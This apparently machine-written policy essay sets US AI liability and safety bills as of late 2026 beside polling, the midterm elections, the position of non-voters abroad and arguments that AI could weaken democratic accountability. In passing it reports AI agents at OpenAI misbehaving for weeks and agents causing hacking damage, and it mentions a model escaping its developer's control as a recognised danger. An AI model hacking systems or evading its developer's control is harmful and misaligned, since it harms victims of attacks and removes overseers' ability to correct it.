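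The Hugging Face attack led to a narrower and harsher bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, which Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced on 1 October. It would apply to anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and did not take reasonable precautions. Murphy says in MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* that the heads of AI companies would have to develop responsibly "or face prison time".

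Prison avoids the judgment-proof problem, in which a company cannot pay the damages it owes, because an executive cannot insure against prison or escape it through the company's bankruptcy. But prosecutors would have to prove what the executive knew, and the bill covers only hacking. The bill might also make developers reluctant to test for dangerous abilities, since a test result is good evidence that they knew. The words "had reason to know" reduce that problem, because a developer could not protect itself simply by not testing.

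In the House, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). It is meant to help people who never bought the product, whose losses are the external costs at the centre of the economic argument. But even if they won in court, they would not be compensated if the developer could not pay.

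Other proposals try to prevent the harm instead of charging for it. Senate negotiators have discussed a duty of care that would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps (Deccan Chronicle, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). Their draft would also let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

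Anthropic has circulated its own draft of an AI safety bill. It would cover only developers of very large models whose AI revenue exceeds $500 million a year or whose AI research spending exceeds $1 billion a year. They would have to test their models, publish the results and admit outside evaluators, who would report any imminent danger to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and a federal judge would have to agree.

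These thresholds look low beside a $1 trillion harm, but no AI incident has clearly reached them yet. The requirement that the danger be near and foreseeable may be harder to meet, since the agents at OpenAI had been misbehaving for weeks before anyone there understood what they could do. In CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. That House bill would let the commerce secretary issue an emergency order against a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

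A selfish company might well propose a bill like Anthropic's, because the bill would replace some stricter state laws and Baker Botts describes nothing in it that would make developers compensate their victims. But the bill would also give the government a power over Anthropic's products that no federal AI law now provides, and Bullock thinks the proposal goes beyond what other frontier developers have offered.

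| Proposal | Main effect on developers | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Liability for defective products | Introduced in 2025, not passed |
| Blackburn's draft | Strict liability, no unfair waivers | Discussion draft from March |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Damages and prison for hacking by agents | Announced on 1 October, not passed |
| CLAIM Act | Easier lawsuits by third parties | Draft from 7 October |
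| Senate duty of care | Proof of reasonable precautions | Under negotiation in September |
| FRONTIER Act | Audits, incident reports, emergency orders | Introduced on 23 July, now under revision |
| Anthropic's draft | Testing, evaluators, court orders | Private draft |

The bill furthest along is probably the FRONTIER Act. Trahan, who wrote it with the Republican Jay Obernolte, is changing it so that stricter state laws would survive, and Lau and colleagues report that she may go ahead without him. She had not released the full text by late November. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the Democrats, who won both chambers in November, to press for rules on frontier models, but says that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Any bill that has not passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in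 January, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

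## How much say the public has over government decisions on AI

Whether Congress passes any of these bills depends partly on how hard voters push for them. By autumn 2026, most Americans were telling pollsters that AI was developing too fast, and the president was refusing to slow it down. This disagreement alone doesn't show that the government underweights the danger, because polls leave out much of what a government has to consider.

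### What Americans tell pollsters

The Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Among Democrats, 76% said it was developing too quickly, compared with 54% of Republicans. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), 67% disapproved of how President Trump was handling AI, and about 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

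ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) describes an October poll with the Washington Post and the polling firm Ipsos. Of those surveyed, 57% said AI was bad for society, 73% saw a high risk of it hacking secure computer systems, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. The Czech news site iDNES.cz reports that the poll surveyed more than 2,500 people and that most Republicans and most Democrats thought the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI.

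The share of people who seem to fear extinction from AI depends heavily on how the question is worded. A Politico poll of 2,064 adults in mid-September let people choose between degrees of risk, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports the results. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports the highest figure.

| What people said about AI | Share of adults |
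|---|---|
| There is a high risk of human extinction (ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos) | 33% |
| It will almost certainly destroy humanity, or there is a significant risk of it (Politico) | 37% |
| The same, or there is a moderate risk (Politico) | 63% |
| It could threaten human survival (International Business Times) | Almost 75% |

These results are compatible. Someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction might call it a moderate risk rather than a high one, and still agree that AI could threaten human survival. We can't tell whether the public is more worried than the experts in the Delphi study without asking people for a probability.

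The answers also don't show how much people would give up to reduce the risk. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted it to continue. Since 63% saw at least a moderate risk, at least 15% of adults saw such a risk but did not want a pause. Similarly, the headline finding of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) is that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. Half the people in the ABC News poll said AI was good for them personally, which means many of those who worry about it also expect to benefit.

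None of these questions required people to choose between slower AI and a Chinese lead, the choice Trump says he faces. In the AP-NORC poll, a little under half said competing with countries such as China was highly important, far fewer than said the same about human control. But respondents rated each goal separately, so the poll doesn't show which goal people who want both would give up.

### What Washington has done, and the argument about China

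On 29 September, the day after the AP-NORC interviews ended, Trump met AI executives at the White House. ABC News reports that he said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. Under this accord, developers later agreed to hire outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would break no law, and a voter who thought the audits were too weak would have no regulator to complain to.

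Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax". He has also opposed slowing down because China might gain an advantage, and a government that fully weighed the danger could oppose it for the same reason.

Suppose pressing on with American AI development carries a 5% chance of disaster, and slowing down would cut that risk to 3%. But slowing down might let China take the lead, and the Chinese system would carry a 10% chance of disaster. A disaster counts as a loss of 100, and a Chinese lead counts as a loss of 10 for Americans even if no disaster follows.

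| Policy | Chance of disaster | Average loss from disaster | Average loss from a Chinese lead | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press on | 5% | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Slow down, with a 20% chance that China takes the lead | 4.4% | 4.4 | 2 | 6.4 |
| Slow down, with a 5% chance that China takes the lead | 3.35% | 3.35 | 0.5 | 3.85 |

Americans do better by slowing down unless the chance of China taking the lead is above about 12%. Two presidents who care equally about the public could therefore make different choices because they disagree about how far behind China is, or whether it would slow down too.

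Trump's other statements make it harder to believe that he has weighed the danger this way. If he thinks the warnings are a hoax, he puts the chance of disaster near zero, and any error would be in his estimate of the probability, which is different from underweighting the risk. The China argument is also stronger against a long pause, during which the United States might lose its lead, than against mandatory audits. The developers have already agreed to outside audits, so requiring the same audits by law would add little delay. Someone could still oppose such a law for fear that officials would later make it stricter.

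### The November 2026 elections

The midterm elections on 3 November were the first chance for voters across the country to respond to the summer's AI accidents. Democrats won both chambers of Congress. It is hard to say how much AI contributed to the result, because surveys differ widely on how much voters cared about it.

In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, which put it 11th out of 16 issues. The economy came first with 84%. In a survey of roughly 100,000 people who voted, described in Boston 25 News' *Inflation, tariffs and a voter revolt* (2026), about a quarter called AI a crucial factor, while about 9 in 10 called the cost of living a crucial or major one. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centers, which house the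 computers that AI runs on, were a major factor for over half of voters.

These figures overstate how many votes AI moved, because a voter who would have chosen the Democrat anyway can truthfully call AI crucial. If 25 in every 100 voters called AI crucial and a tenth of them switched from the Republican to the Democrat because of it, the gap between the parties would change by 5 points. That would decide a close race, but it would not explain why Republicans lost a Senate seat in South Carolina, which Trump carried by 18 points in 2024.

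*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) reports on an August survey of 1,000 adults. People who opposed data centers near their homes were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after allowing for party, ideology and demographics. This is some evidence that the issue influenced votes. But Trump strongly supported data centers, so voters who had turned against him for other reasons may have turned against data centers as well.

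When the researchers asked opponents for their reasons, 28% cited environmental harm and 15% cited noise and other damage to the quality of life. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the companies that make it, and 10% mentioned electricity and water bills. Voters then approved 40 of 41 ballot measures limiting data centers. These votes show that people can act quickly against a visible harm near their homes. But keeping a data center out of a town does not change how carefully a developer tests its models, and the developer can build somewhere else.

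### What the industry's money bought

Two groups of political committees, Public First and Leading the Future, spent more than $117 million between them. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), Public First supported candidates who wanted stricter rules, and Leading the Future supported light federal regulation.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
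|---|---|---|
| Backers include | Anthropic and Dario Amodei | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman |
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates who won | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48 |

Leading the Future's better record mostly reflects whom it chose to support, since a committee can win almost every time by funding candidates who are already certain to win. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports The Intercept's finding that the two networks put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* (Daily Caller News Foundation) cites WIRED's finding that most of the competitive candidates Leading the Future backed lost.

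The committee's best-known success came in June, when Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, but Public First spent $15 million supporting him, so his defeat is not evidence that the side with more money wins.

Money may matter more as a warning to other politicians. A member of Congress who sees $8 million spent to defeat one supporter of regulation might avoid the subject even if nobody spends money against her. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Joe Biden, thinks that after this election members will fear voters more than the industry's spending. Some candidates the industry supported fit his view. For example, Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, endorsed state AI regulation after Leading the Future had spent more than $2 million supporting him. Brockman also cancelled a planned $25 million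 donation after OpenAI employees protested.

Voters who want strict rules have reason to be wary of Public First too. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that half of the $80 million it had raised came from Anthropic. The candidates it supports may sincerely want to protect the public, but Anthropic, a frontier developer, helped decide which of them voters heard about.

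### Whether accountability is late or failing

The election gave politicians a reason to take AI seriously, and some are already responding. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), the Republican lobbyist Greta Joynes says the "beat China" message did not resonate where it needed to. If other Republicans agree with her, the president will find it harder to keep his party united against regulation.

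But voters could not remove Trump, who made the decision. He was not on the ballot, and the Constitution bars him from a third term, so the losses fell on other Republicans. He can veto bills until January 2029. The experts in the Delphi study estimated harm by 2030, so if the country has to wait for a new president, most of that period will have passed before any strict law takes effect.

The Senate's 60-vote threshold also makes a law easier to block than to pass. The same rule would make a good AI law harder for a later Congress to repeal, but for now it favours the status quo, in which there is no such law.

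Voters who want AI to be developed more slowly also have no obvious party to choose. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who fears losing his job to self-driving trucks, told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

Government accountability to the public on AI seems slow rather than absent. It was faster on data centers because towns and states could act without waiting for Washington. If the new Congress concentrated on data centers, which voters noticed, and left the testing of dangerous models to the companies, it would be fair to call that a failure of accountability. It would also fit the earlier evidence that voters reward relief after a disaster and ignore prevention.

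### People who cannot vote in either country

About 6.5 billion people, or almost four in five, live outside the United States and China. In the example about slowing down, the chance of disaster was 5% if the United States pressed on and 4.4% if it slowed down, which carried a 20% chance of a Chinese lead. Someone in Brazil who cared only about disaster would want the United States to slow down. The American government would press on, because it also counted the harm to Americans from losing the lead. Neither would be wrong about the probabilities, but the American decision gives no weight to the Brazilian's exposure. Someone in Japan who feared Chinese power might agree with the American government, but her opinion would not count either.

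The United Nations is the only body in which nearly every country has a seat, but it has little power over decisions on AI. The United States and China can each veto any binding Security Council resolution. In 2025 the General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists to assess AI and a yearly dialogue between governments, but both can only inform and advise. Similarly, the Marshall Islanders had a right to petition the UN about nuclear tests, but the tests continued.

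The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue with each other on AI. These talks could do more for outsiders than the UN can, because the two governments control most of the leading developers. If the talks convinced each side that the other would also slow down, the main American argument against slowing down would be much weaker. But other countries are not part of the talks, and the two governments could agree to protect themselves from each other's AI without protecting anyone else.

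Regulators abroad have more immediate power, because developers want to sell in their countries. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. About four weeks later OpenAI restored the service with clearer privacy notices and an age check. Regulators in a large market such as the European Union can ask for more, and companies may find it simpler to follow their rules everywhere.

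This power does little to stop a developer from training or using a dangerous model elsewhere, as the intrusion into Australia's Medicare website showed. A foreign court could award damages for such an attack, but if the developer had few assets there, the victim might need an American court to enforce the judgment.

The governments of the Netherlands and Taiwan could in principle slow AI development everywhere by restricting exports. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of those chips. Both governments depend on the United States for security, so they would be unlikely to restrict exports against its wishes.

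People not yet born depend on others to represent them. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who can investigate public bodies and make recommendations but cannot overrule them. In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court ordered parliament to strengthen a climate law because it left too much of the burden for the years after 2030. But the court acted for young people who were already alive and could bring a case. An AI disaster that caused extinction would leave no later generation to bring one, so a court would have to act beforehand, based on a forecast.

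### What outsiders can know about public influence in China

Foreign researchers can read China's AI rules but can see little of how officials decide on them. In April 2023 China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI and invited comments. The final version, published in July, was more lenient, which shows that some objections mattered. The regulator did not explain whose objections these were, and Chinese technology companies had at least as much reason to object as the public did.

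Governments sometimes change policy after public protests even where there are no competitive elections. Protests against Covid-19 restrictions spread through Chinese cities in late November 2022, and the government dropped most of the restrictions in early December. But the virus was already spreading out of control and the economy was suffering, so nobody outside the leadership can say how much the protests contributed to the decision.

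Opinion polls are a weaker guide to public opinion in China than in the United States, because people may hesitate to criticise government policy to a stranger and pollsters cannot ask freely about it. This makes it hard to tell whether a strict Chinese rule on AI is a response to public worries about jobs or fraud, or mostly to leaders' own worries about control.

### If rulers come to need fewer people

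The public's influence could also shrink. In the coalition model, leaders protect the people whose support they need, and several writers argue that AI will reduce the number of people whose support is needed. Drago and Laine argue this in *The Intelligence Curse* by comparing AI with oil.

According to one argument, governments look after ordinary people partly because people produce taxable income and can vote a government out or threaten it with revolt. If AI can do most jobs more cheaply, the tax incentive weakens. Governments would get most of their revenue from a few companies that own AI systems, chips and power plants. They would then gain less by paying for schools, healthcare and reliable courts, and people without wages would have less money and bargaining power to demand them.

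Suppose a training programme costs $100 million and raises workers' lifetime earnings by $450 million. A government that takes a third in tax gets back $150 million, so it has a selfish reason to fund the programme. If AI took over much of the work and the programme raised earnings by $240 million instead, the government would get back only $80 million. A government interested only in revenue would then cancel the programme, even though it would still raise workers' earnings by more than twice its cost.

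The same reasoning applies to protection from disasters, which Drago and Laine discuss less. If an epidemic stopped a tenth of the population from working for a year, the loss would be about 6% of national income if labour earned 60% of that income, but only about 1% if labour earned 10%. In the second case, a government that cared only about tax revenue would have about a sixth as much reason to prevent the epidemic, and might protect its data centers more carefully than its cities.

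von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reaches a similar conclusion from the history of democracy. He reviews research on why rulers ever chose to share power. Rulers who needed large armies found it easier to recruit soldiers if they also gave them the vote, and most European laws on universal suffrage came around the time of major wars. Taxpayers who funded those wars also wanted political rights in return. Later, industry needed educated workers, who could bargain for more. Automated weapons and automated work would undo much of this, and cheap surveillance would make repression easier.

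In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) describes an unlikely but extreme outcome in which rulers would have no incentive to replace lost wages with a universal basic income. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that no ruler would need to intend such an outcome. Governments, markets and culture serve human interests partly because they depend on human participation, and each small decision to replace people with AI weakens that dependence.

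### The evidence from oil

Oil states show what can happen when a government's income does not depend on its people. *The Intelligence Curse* cites work by the political scientists Eibl and Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s, and each then had a single autocratic ruler for decades. From 1995 to 2014, both received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor.

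Since both rulers had similar oil income, oil alone cannot explain the difference. Eibl and Hertog argue that some rulers, including Oman's, faced credible threats of revolt and spent money on their people to prevent it. The comparison therefore supports half of the argument. A ruler who doesn't need his people's taxes may neglect them, but he will still look after them if he fears them. Drago and Laine reply that AI would remove that fear too, because surveillance could reveal a revolt early and drones could defeat it. Their prediction depends on AI removing the fear of revolt, and oil states provide no evidence that it would.

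Researchers also disagree about the role of fear. Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolution was the main reason democracy spread, and gives more weight to armies and skilled workers. If he is right, automation threatens democracy even where nobody was likely to revolt. If Eibl and Hertog's explanation applies more widely, people could keep some influence as long as they can still cause trouble.

Norway is the most hopeful case. It was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but countries that were already quite democratic did not. On that evidence, the United States has better prospects than China.

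It is hard to know how much harm oil itself does. Oil may make up most of a country's income because war or bad government has left it with few other industries, so dependence on oil could be a result of bad government rather than a cause. AI companies also differ from oil wells in having many domestic customers, at least while those customers have money to spend.

### Objections to the comparison

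Governments also protect people who do not work. Retired people earn little in wages and cannot strike, yet rich democracies spend heavily on their pensions and healthcare, partly because they vote. Votes would still protect people after automation as long as those who count them, and the police and soldiers who enforce the result, still did their jobs. The danger is greatest if AI replaces these workers, because a leader who lost an election could then stay in power without the cooperation of many others.

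Workers might also become richer while their share of the economy shrinks. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that in twelve industrialised economies, labour's share of income is above the level that would maximise wages. For example, if national income doubled from 100 to 200 while labour's share fell from 60% to 40%, total wages would rise from 60 to 80. But capital owners' income would rise from 40 to 120, and they could spend some of it on politics. The paper acknowledges that this could endanger democracy unless workers own much of the capital themselves, as Norwegians do through their sovereign wealth fund.

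Drago and Laine accept that some people will always prefer a human teacher or nurse, but argue that parents without wages could not pay the teacher and the government would have no financial reason to. Competition might make AI cheap, so that no small group controls it. Carvalho thinks this would limit how powerful the largest companies become, but governments and rich people would still need other people's work less.

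American employers still need workers, with unemployment at 4.2% in November 2026 according to Boston 25 News, so the argument is a prediction about much more capable AI. Drago and Laine suggest checking it by watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If taxes on AI companies approach those levels, voters will have less economic influence to demand safety rules. Norway's experience suggests that voters should secure strong institutions before the money arrives.
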